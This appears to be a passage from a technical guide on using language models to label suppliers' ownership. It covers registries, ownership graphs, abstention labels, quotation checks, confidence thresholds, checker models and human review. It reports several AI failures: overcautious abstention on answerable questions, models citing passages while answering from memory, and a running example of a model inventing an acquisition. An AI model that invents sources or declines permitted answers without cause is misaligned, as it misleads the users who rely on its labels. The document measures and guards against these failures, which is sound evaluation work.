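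The healthcare results show how little a name can reveal. Given only the provider's name, the model found 5.2% of the right answers on average across specialties, slightly less than the 5.9% expected from random choice among 17 equally common specialties. It had to answer with ten-character codes, so it may also have failed to match the codes to the specialties. Training would have helped with that, but the trained model scored no more than 22.1% when given only summaries.

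The industry scores after training are harder to interpret because Alam and Riloff did not train a version on names alone. The trained model scored 66.4% with its own summaries, 20 points above the untrained model given only names. Some of that gain must come from learning the categories, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the summaries.

Small differences between the trained models may be due to chance. With 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 snippets, the industry score was 68.6%, 76.8%, 81.7%, 77.7% and 81.0% respectively. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall at 15 snippets and recover at 20. The 0.6-point gain from adding Llama's summaries to the snippets is therefore weak evidence that the summaries help.

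On the healthcare task, smaller classifiers gained more from combining snippets with summaries. BERT, an older language model, scored 48.5% with snippets alone and 68.7% with GPT-4o mini's summaries added. It is unclear what the summaries contributed, because BERT scored only 11.8% with them alone.

Search may also have been especially helpful for industry codes because some websites publish the codes' descriptions. One snippet listed Gold Hills's business as "gold & silver ores", the wording of an official industry category. Using a published answer is sensible in practice, but a private firm's owner is less likely to appear in a search snippet.

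Alam and Riloff also tested whether accepting only confident labels would reduce errors. GPT-4o mini didn't provide suitable confidence scores, so they used two smaller classifiers. With a threshold of 0.60, the better one, Longformer, reached 91% precision and 60% recall. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased precision to 96% but reduced recall to about 30%. If those averages applied to 1,000 companies, the lower threshold would give about 600 correct labels and 59 wrong ones, and the higher threshold about 300 correct and 12 wrong. Another source or a person would have to label the rest.

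### What ownership sources cover and omit

An official ownership source should be more reliable than a search snippet, but it may not include the company. The subsidiary lists in Exhibit 21 cover only companies that file annual reports with the SEC. If Oberhaus Group were a private German company, it would normally have no Exhibit 21.

Lists of subsidiaries can have up to 2,780 entries and still omit minor subsidiaries, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company is independent. The lists give each subsidiary's name and place of incorporation but no SEC identification number. Amin therefore had to match names to find subsidiaries that also filed their own reports, and made only 246 links for 200,869 subsidiaries. The count is presumably low partly because many subsidiaries don't file their own reports, so it doesn't show how often name matching succeeds.

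The legal entity identifier (LEI) system covers companies in many countries. As Dun (2017) explains in slides for GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, each holder reports its ultimate parent and its direct parent, the lowest-level company whose consolidated accounts include it. A holder can also give a reason for not naming a parent. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists three accepted reasons, and they call for different labels in the purchasing department's system:

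| Entry for the parent | Label it supports |
|---|---|
| A named parent | SUBSIDIARY |
| No parent exists | INDEPENDENT |
| The parent has no LEI | SUBSIDIARY, with the owner unnamed |
| The company opted out for exceptional reasons | INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE |

If the department's software imported only the parent's name, the last three entries would all become blank fields. The software should therefore import the reason as well.

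GLEIF can count a record's parent information as complete even if the company only gave an accepted reason for not naming a parent. According to Manolova, 93.13% of LEI records had complete parent information in October 2025. Only 135,451 records, about 4% of the total, had at least one valid parent entry. GLEIF's 2026 business report put the share with a direct parent at 8%, possibly because it also counted parents without an LEI.

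The entries can also be out of date. GLEIF has LEI issuers recheck each record at its annual renewal. If Oberhaus sold a subsidiary a month after a renewal, the old link could remain for another 11 months, or longer if the holder let the registration lapse. The US registry behind Gupta's benchmark has similar delays.

GLEIF has tried using language models to fill gaps. In a pilot that Manolova describes, models extracted subsidiaries from annual reports and found about as many as people did, including some that people had missed. Software then checked the results in several stages. Manolova doesn't give a rate of false links, which would matter if such results entered the registry.

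### Adding an ownership graph to the model

Even complete ownership data can be hard for a model to use, because control may run through several companies. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, by Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), gives an example based on data from a European central bank.

In the example, a company controls another if it owns more than 50% of the shares, either directly or together with companies it controls. The ultimate controller is the company at the top that no other company controls. The question is who ultimately controls MyBank, which has four shareholders:

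- AlphaCorp owns 40%.
- Alpha2Corp, a subsidiary of AlphaCorp, owns 11%.
- Beta Corp Spa, also a subsidiary of AlphaCorp, owns 24.5%.
- BetaCorp, which controls AlphaCorp, owns 24.5%.

BetaCorp controls MyBank because it controls all the other shareholders. A language model without the ownership data guessed correctly that Alpha2Corp belonged to AlphaCorp. It added their stakes of 40% and 11% to get 51% and concluded that AlphaCorp controlled MyBank, because it had no data showing that BetaCorp controlled AlphaCorp.

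The researchers then trained the model on the ownership data as text. It still chose AlphaCorp, but this time because it confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa and so treated AlphaCorp's owner as its subsidiary.

By the paper's definition, AlphaCorp controls MyBank but is not the ultimate controller. The purchasing department's label would be SUBSIDIARY either way. The error would matter when the department grouped its suppliers, because MyBank would appear under the wrong ultimate parent.

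To help the model tell similar names apart, Nishat and colleagues gave it information about each company's position in the ownership graph, a network in which companies and people are points and links such as ownership and control connect them. They used a method called TransE, which learns a vector for every company and every type of link so that

x_h + r ≈ x_t.

Here x_h is the vector of the company where a link starts, x_t is the vector of the company where it ends, and r is the vector for the type of link. If r stands for "controls", adding it to BetaCorp's vector should give a vector close to AlphaCorp's. BetaCorp and Beta Corp Spa have similar names but different links, so they should get different vectors.

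A language model can't use these vectors directly, because its own vectors have a different size and meaning. The researchers therefore trained a small network to convert them. Its simplest version is

H_e = W x_e + b,

where x_e is the company's graph vector, W and b are learned values, and H_e is a vector the language model can process. The model receives H_e together with the vectors for the words in the question. The researchers first trained only the conversion, leaving the language model unchanged, and then trained the conversion together with part of the language model.

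The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers to 13,008 questions about company ownership and related links. The comparison models learned the same facts as text, so the difference measures the effect of adding the graph vectors.

| Model | Trained on text | With graph vectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 76.6 | 90.1 | 13.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.0 | 48.8 | 10.8 |
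| Vicuna 13B | 64.8 | 71.3 | 6.5 |

All three models improved, but they are small and old, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. The smallest did best, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how well each model adapted to this training. A current model might need less help to follow a chain of ownership written out in the prompt.

The task was also easier than classifying Tarnwick, for two reasons. Many of the questions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether one company controls another. Each question also came with the company's entry in the graph, so the system didn't have to identify the company first. If Tarnwick were missing from the graph, the system would have no vector to add.

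The researchers disguised the names in the ownership data so the models could not rely on what they had learned about those companies in earlier training. That makes the gains easier to attribute to the graph vectors, but the test can't show what a model does when the graph conflicts with what it learned earlier.

### From evidence to a label

Retrieved text can help a model choose a label even when it contains no evidence about the company. In *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing*, Dong and Quan asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to assign industry codes to 2,372 businesses based on their descriptions. In the retrieval condition, they added passages from the official codebook, which defines the categories.

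| Length of code | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 23.1% | 17.2% |
| 4 digits | 7.7% | 29.7% |
| 6 digits | 3.5% | 24.7% |

Dong and Quan explain that accuracy fell on the two-digit codes because the retrieved passages led the model to give six-digit codes even when the prompt asked for two digits. They counted those answers as wrong.

The table supports this explanation. Every correct six-digit code begins with the correct two-digit code, so asking for six digits and keeping the first two would have given the correct two-digit code for at least 24.7% of businesses, more than in either two-digit condition.

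For Tarnwick, the equivalent of the codebook would be a definition of "subsidiary". It could help the model decide whether a 40% shareholder counts as a parent, but it would not show who the shareholders are. The department should check that its system retrieves evidence about the company as well as definitions of the labels.

The model may also answer from what it learned in training, even when the prompt contains correct evidence. Nishat and colleagues cite earlier work on such conflicts as a weakness of adding facts to the prompt. In Alam and Riloff's healthcare experiment, adding GPT-4o mini's own summaries to the snippets lowered its score from 72.8% to 70.5%. They suspect a related effect, in which the summaries biased the model towards its existing assumptions, although a drop this small could also be chance.

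The department could test whether the model answers from memory instead of from the document it is given, using suppliers that changed owners after the model's training data ended. It would give the model a document that names the new owner and count how often the model names the old one. If the owners had not changed, the model could answer correctly from memory, and the test would not reveal the problem.

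### Checking stored links against the web

Retrieval can also be used to check a database after a model has filled it in. In *An Automated LLM-based Pipeline for Asset-Level Database Creation to Assess Deforestation Impact*, Menon and Serban (2025) had a model extract mines, power stations and other assets, along with their owners, locations and products, from the SEC filings of 15 companies. They then checked the entries against a commercial database and the web.

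For the web check, software searched Google and ranked the results. Llama 3 used those results to answer a question about the asset, and Gemma 2 judged whether the answer matched the database entry. Using different models reduces the risk that a model will approve its own mistake, though both could still make the same one.

The check covered assets that the commercial database lacked. The share of assets with some form of validation rose from 6% to 33% for Dominion Energy and from 0.7% to 6.4% for ConocoPhillips. Even with both checks, most assets at every company in the results remained unvalidated, partly because many had no name to search for.

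Average agreement with the web ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 by company, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 did not always mean an entry was wrong, because the extracted data often included joint-venture partners and minority owners while web pages named only the main owner, and the check scored such cases as 0. It also gave a 0 when the search returned incomplete or irrelevant results. The prompt's wording also affected the scores. Detailed instructions to Gemma 2 produced an average of about 0.15, and a single-line instruction raised it by about 0.28.

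If the department used this check on the stored link between Tarnwick and Oberhaus, it would need to record whether a "no" meant the search had found the founders' names or had found nothing about Tarnwick's owners.

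## Abstention, evidence checks and human review

Even a thorough search will find no ownership evidence for some suppliers. The purchasing department then needs controls that keep the model from inventing an owner, or that catch the invention before anyone relies on it. Most tests of such controls have used fact-checking or general questions. None of the studies below counted invented acquisitions that changed a company's label, although one asked models to recognise headlines about acquisitions.

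### An "insufficient evidence" label

The Tarnwick prompt included the label INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE but didn't define it. A model could interpret the label as meaning that it is unsure or that the record doesn't contain the answer, and these differ whenever the model recalls something about the company, rightly or wrongly. The prompt should therefore tell the model to use the label if no supplied field or document names a parent company or states that there is none.

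In *MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about short videos, the method works through the available evidence and returns the label "insufficient" if it reaches the end without finding enough to judge the claim. The department could likewise assign the label itself whenever its searches find nothing about the owner, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's estimate of whether it has enough information.

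Contradictory evidence needs a separate label, for instance when one registry names a parent and another records that there is none. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models claims with evidence that fact-checkers had collected, and let them answer "supported", "refuted", "insufficient" or "conflicting". On 35 claims with insufficient evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra still chose "supported" or "refuted" three times, Claude Sonnet 5 seven times and gpt-oss-120b ten times. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the four models tested chose "supported" or "refuted" in 59% to 64% of cases when the prompt only named the four labels. The range fell to 21% to 48% when the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it, so the label is worth defining carefully.

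In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to a sparse record by giving two Qwen models 300 claims with passages written only for other claims. The nine-billion-parameter model still reached a verdict on 43 claims, 27 of them correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so on 21, 17 of them correctly. The correct verdicts may have come from facts the models recalled or from passages that happened to be relevant.

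A model can also answer "not enough information" too often. When the researchers supplied the proper evidence, the larger Qwen model gave that answer for 151 of the 300 claims, although it was correct for only 45 of the 300. The model got 156 verdicts right, compared with 186 for the smaller model. In one case, a court report said that "the pair" who had thrown bacon at a mosque each received eight months in prison. The larger model did not confirm the prison terms because the report didn't name the men. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model, so a different prompt might have narrowed the gap.

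Training can make overuse of the option to decline much worse. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) found that small models trained on examples of refusals declined to answer up to 95% of science questions for which declining was never correct. Without that option, they were as accurate as before the training. Such a model would get an excellent score from a department that tested its classifier only on sparse records.

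### A source for every claimed relationship

Another control requires the model to support each relationship with an exact quotation and the name of the field or document it comes from. A program then checks that the quotation occurs there and contains the claimed owner's name. For Tarnwick, the model would have to quote a field that mentions Oberhaus. No field does, so the program rejects the claim without needing data on who owns Tarnwick.

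The program must also control the label. If it only deletes the sentence about Oberhaus, the label SUBSIDIARY will stay in the database without a reason. *FinVerify* (2026), a checker for financial calculations, discards any quotation it can't find in the evidence. Fixed rules then determine the verdict, which is ABSTAIN if required evidence is missing. The department could similarly allow SUBSIDIARY only if the program has accepted at least one quotation about a parent.

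In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), a check of this kind turned the remaining plausible errors in extracted engineering data into missing values. Later software can detect missing values, but not errors that look like any other entry. The check also lowered recall.

A quotation can be genuine and still not support the claim. In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, the claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The models quoted an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365 as a refutation. The program accepted the quotation because it appeared in the supplied text. For Tarnwick, a sentence about the unrelated German firm Tarnwick Controls GmbH could pass too, unless the program also compared registration numbers.

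The program also can't detect an influence on the model's answer that the output doesn't mention. Suppose Tarnwick's description called it "an Oberhaus certified partner". The model might quote this phrase accurately but answer SUBSIDIARY mainly because Tarnwick's name resembles those of subsidiaries in its training data. The program would find the quotation and the name Oberhaus, and accept the claim. A person would have to notice that a certified partner is not a subsidiary.

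Even a relevant citation does not show where the model got its answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the supplied passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. Models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested, depending on the model, and the rate rose when the replacement year was further from the true one. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation.

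Abbas and colleagues also tried models trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. These models did no better than chance at identifying answers that the language model gave from memory, even though the cited passages now contradicted those answers. A simple search of the passage for the year would have caught the mismatch. In normal use, though, the passage often contains the same fact that the language model recalls, and then neither check reveals that the language model ignored the passage.

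The rule also removes correct recollections, such as HEICO's ownership of Blue Aerospace, just as an instruction to use only the record does. The department could keep rejected owners in a separate list of leads to check, as long as no other system uses the list as data.

Some rejections result from formatting or from the design of the rules. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a program that checks the evidence, names and numbers that a model lists for each claim about credit cards. The program rejected 80.3% of claims from GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high mainly because many claims cited the wrong type of evidence. The program also treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. It did not check the prose, so it would miss a name that the model mentioned there but didn't list.

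*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports the same problem. Its program found the exact quotation for 90.12% of 5.4 million entries about plants and animals. Of the entries that failed, 37.1% were for a single trait whose evidence was in a field the program didn't search. A checker for company relationships would need to search every field the model can read and treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same.

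### When to label automatically

A confidence threshold needs a label, an estimate of the probability that it is right, and the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose a wrong label costs 10 units and a manual review costs 1. If the label is right with probability p, automatic labelling is cheaper when

10 × (1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9.

The department should therefore accept a label automatically only above 90% confidence. This matches the earlier confidence target of 0.9, where a wrong answer lost 9 points. A label needs a higher threshold if assigning it wrongly carries a larger penalty. For example, if the penalty for a false INDEPENDENT were 50 units, the threshold for that label would be 98%.

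The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they choose the wrong label 5% of the time, the expected loss per review rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 units, and the threshold falls to 85%.

The threshold also depends on the model's confidence being calibrated. Suppose 1,000 labels each have a stated confidence of 95%. If 950 are right, accepting them all costs 500 units, half the cost of reviewing them. If only 700 are right, it costs 3,000. The overconfidence that Schmoll and Jatowt found in company classification would make such a threshold nearly useless.

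An early study of this approach, *Decoding Unstructured Text* (Boehnke, Pontikes and Bhargava, 2024), had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decide whether each of 1,022 press-release headlines was about a company acquisition or merger. The models also stated their confidence and classified each headline up to 25 times. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation with their own labels.

Accepting only labels with 100% average confidence raised the correlation by 0.19 but left about 450 more headlines unresolved than using no threshold. Repetition improved accuracy only in combination with the 100% threshold, because the models mostly gave the same answer each time. GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 25 runs for at least 88% of headlines.

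These models are long out of date, and the task differed from the Tarnwick classification because the headline contained the evidence. Boehnke and colleagues also excluded 133 headlines on which their two experts disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases. Under their detailed instructions, a headline announcing that an acquisition would not happen still counted as being about an acquisition. A positive label from such a classifier would therefore be a reason to read the press release, but not evidence of ownership.

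### Three sources of confidence

A department can ask the model for its confidence, read the probability that the model gave to the label's token, or run the prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared these signals on four text-classification datasets in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-32B. AUROC measures how well each signal ranks right labels above wrong ones, and cost is relative to asking for a label alone.

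| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Agreement across four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by token probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0 |

The weighted version accounts for the other digits the model could have written when it stated its confidence. All four signals ranked labels better than random numbers, but none had a lower calibration error. A 90% threshold on any of them would not reliably mean that nine in ten accepted labels were right.

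Stated confidence also allows few distinct thresholds. On one dataset of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels gave an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold would reject a share between those two. The weighted version required rejecting only 28.1%.

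Token probability is less informative when the model writes its reason first, as in the Tarnwick prompt. Xu examined 279 such replies from one model, and the lowest probability it gave to any verdict it chose was 0.99998, because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. Once a model has written that Oberhaus acquired Tarnwick, it will probably give SUBSIDIARY a probability close to 1.

Repeated runs can agree on the same invented relationship, particularly if the model associates certain kinds of company with certain groups. Combining runs doesn't guarantee calibration on new data either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer. Before retraining, the calibration error was 17.62 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.53 on unfamiliar ones.

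Other studies rank the signals differently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers. The department should therefore choose both the signal and the threshold by testing them on suppliers whose owners it has verified. Han and colleagues similarly used known groups to set a threshold for matching records. The test suppliers should include small private firms, since a threshold that works for famous companies may fail for Tarnwick.

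Training a model to abstain may not be better than using a threshold. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A threshold is also easier to change when the consequences of an error change.

### A second model as checker

A second model can receive the record, the claimed relationship and the cited passage, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. It can catch errors that a text search misses, such as treating a certified partner as a subsidiary. But it may make the same mistake as the first model, especially if the prompt asks whether Oberhaus owns Tarnwick. A safer prompt asks what ownership relationship, if any, the passage describes, and leaves out the first model's label.

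Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded others' answers also tended to overrate less accurate models, because the graders accepted wrong answers that they shared with the models they graded.

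Choosing a checker from another company may help less than expected, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The published totals imply that in at least 87 of those 115 cases, both models wrongly answered "not enough information". Most of the shared errors were therefore overcautious, so the result doesn't show how often two models would invent the same owner.

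Another test used a full checking procedure, in which some models proposed quotations for and against a claim and another judged each quotation without knowing which side had proposed it. Letting this procedure overrule the smaller Qwen model raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 195. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority gave 196 at a similar cost. Six versions of the procedure each replaced between 3.8% and 5.1% of the original model's correct verdicts with wrong ones.

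A better classifier's errors can be harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that strong models' wrong solutions tend to be consistent and well structured, and that checkers accept them more often than the clumsy errors of weaker models. The department should therefore test its checker on false links from the classifier it uses. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical images, offers a suitable design. It gives each checker only wrong answers, hides which model produced them, and compares how often the checker accepts its own errors and those of other models.

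### Combining an instruction with a gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined two controls. The first was an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The second was a gate, a program that blocks an answer if its support score is too low. The gate calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A is the agreement among three runs, P is the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text.

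The main test had 50 handwritten questions in five groups of ten. One group was answerable. The other four groups covered questions with no answer in the text, questions with contradictory sources, questions paired with related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable questions with a demand for a confident answer. The table shows how often each model hallucinated, which usually meant answering when it should have abstained.

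| Model | No control | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. The gate blocked none of the answerable questions, but it let through seven of the ten answers based on contradictory sources. The models had consistently picked one source and repeated its words, so all three parts of the score looked good.

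Hintsanen concludes that both controls, the instruction and the gate, are necessary. The results support this only for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, and adding the gate to the instruction changed its result by just one question. The gate helped that model more in another test, with 100 questions and no supplied text, where it raised the number of abstentions from 62 with the instruction alone to 100. For the other two models, the instruction was enough in both tests. Using both controls takes about 22 model calls per question.

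The gate could also miss the Tarnwick error. Suppose the model names Oberhaus in all three runs (A = 1), gives similar answers to a reworded prompt (P = 0.8), and uses few words from the record (C = 0.1). Then S = 1 − 1.9/3 ≈ 0.37, and the gate accepts the answer. High agreement offsets the missing evidence because the formula averages the three parts. For company labels, the department should separately require a supporting source.

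### What reviewers need to see

Reviewers get the cases that other controls could not settle. They can recognise a wrong company, an outdated document or a misread phrase, but only if they see the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw no explanation. In that work, retrieved passages were a safer aid. A reviewer who first reads the claim that Oberhaus acquired Tarnwick in 2021 may look only for evidence that confirms it.

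The department should show reviewers the complete record, including its blank fields, before the model's answer. For each claimed owner, the reviewer needs the quotation with its surrounding text, the document's date, and the registration numbers of both companies. The screen should also list the sources the software searched without success and mark any claim that has no source. Reviewers also need an INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE option, or they will have to guess as the model did.

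Asking several reviewers can help if they work independently. Boehnke and colleagues give a formula for this. If each of m reviewers is right with probability p on a question with two answers, and all of them agree, the probability that they are right is

pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

If three reviewers independently answer a yes-or-no question and are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer has about a 98% chance of being right (0.512/0.520). However, they would all agree on only 52% of cases, and the calculation fails if all three have read the same false explanation.

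OpenSanctions has its analysts review everything its models extract, but a department with many suppliers may review only the uncertain cases. It should also check a random sample of the labels it accepted automatically, because otherwise no one would review a relationship that the model invented with high confidence. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the error rate among all the automatically accepted labels is probably below about 3%.

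### How to test the whole system

The department can test its classifier and controls together with records for which it knows the right response:

1. Collect suppliers whose ownership it has verified, both subsidiaries and independent companies, with records that contain the evidence.
2. Copy these records and remove all the ownership evidence from the copies, including any in the description. Do this for both kinds of company, so that a blank field gives no clue to the label. If the model may use only the record, the right label for every copy is INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE.
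3. Add made-up companies, after checking that no real company has the same name. Any owner the model names for them is an invention.
4. Add documents about companies with similar names to some of the sparse records, to see whether the controls accept evidence about the wrong firm.
5. Run each record several times, and use the deletion test to find out which unsupported claims change the label.

The results should list wrong labels, abstentions and unsupported claims separately. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026) similarly reports results for each label alongside a rate of unsafe actions, so that readers do not mistake a cautious model for a competent one. The table shows a constructed example with 100 complete records, 100 copies without ownership evidence and 100 made-up companies.

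| Result | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records: wrong labels | 3 | 0 |
| Complete records: abstentions | 1 | 40 |
| Copies without evidence: definite labels | 28 | 10 |
| Made-up companies: definite labels | 28 | 10 |
| Explanations with an unsupported owner | 64 | 15 |
| Right responses in total | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |

Both classifiers respond correctly 80% of the time, but they suit different data. Suppose a wrong label counts as a loss of 10 units, and each abstention leads to a review that counts as a loss of 1. The total loss on the complete records is then 31 units with A and 40 with B. If half of the definite labels on the sparse copies are wrong, the total loss on the copies is 212 units with A and 140 with B. With these values, B has the lower loss when more than about 11% of the department's records are sparse.
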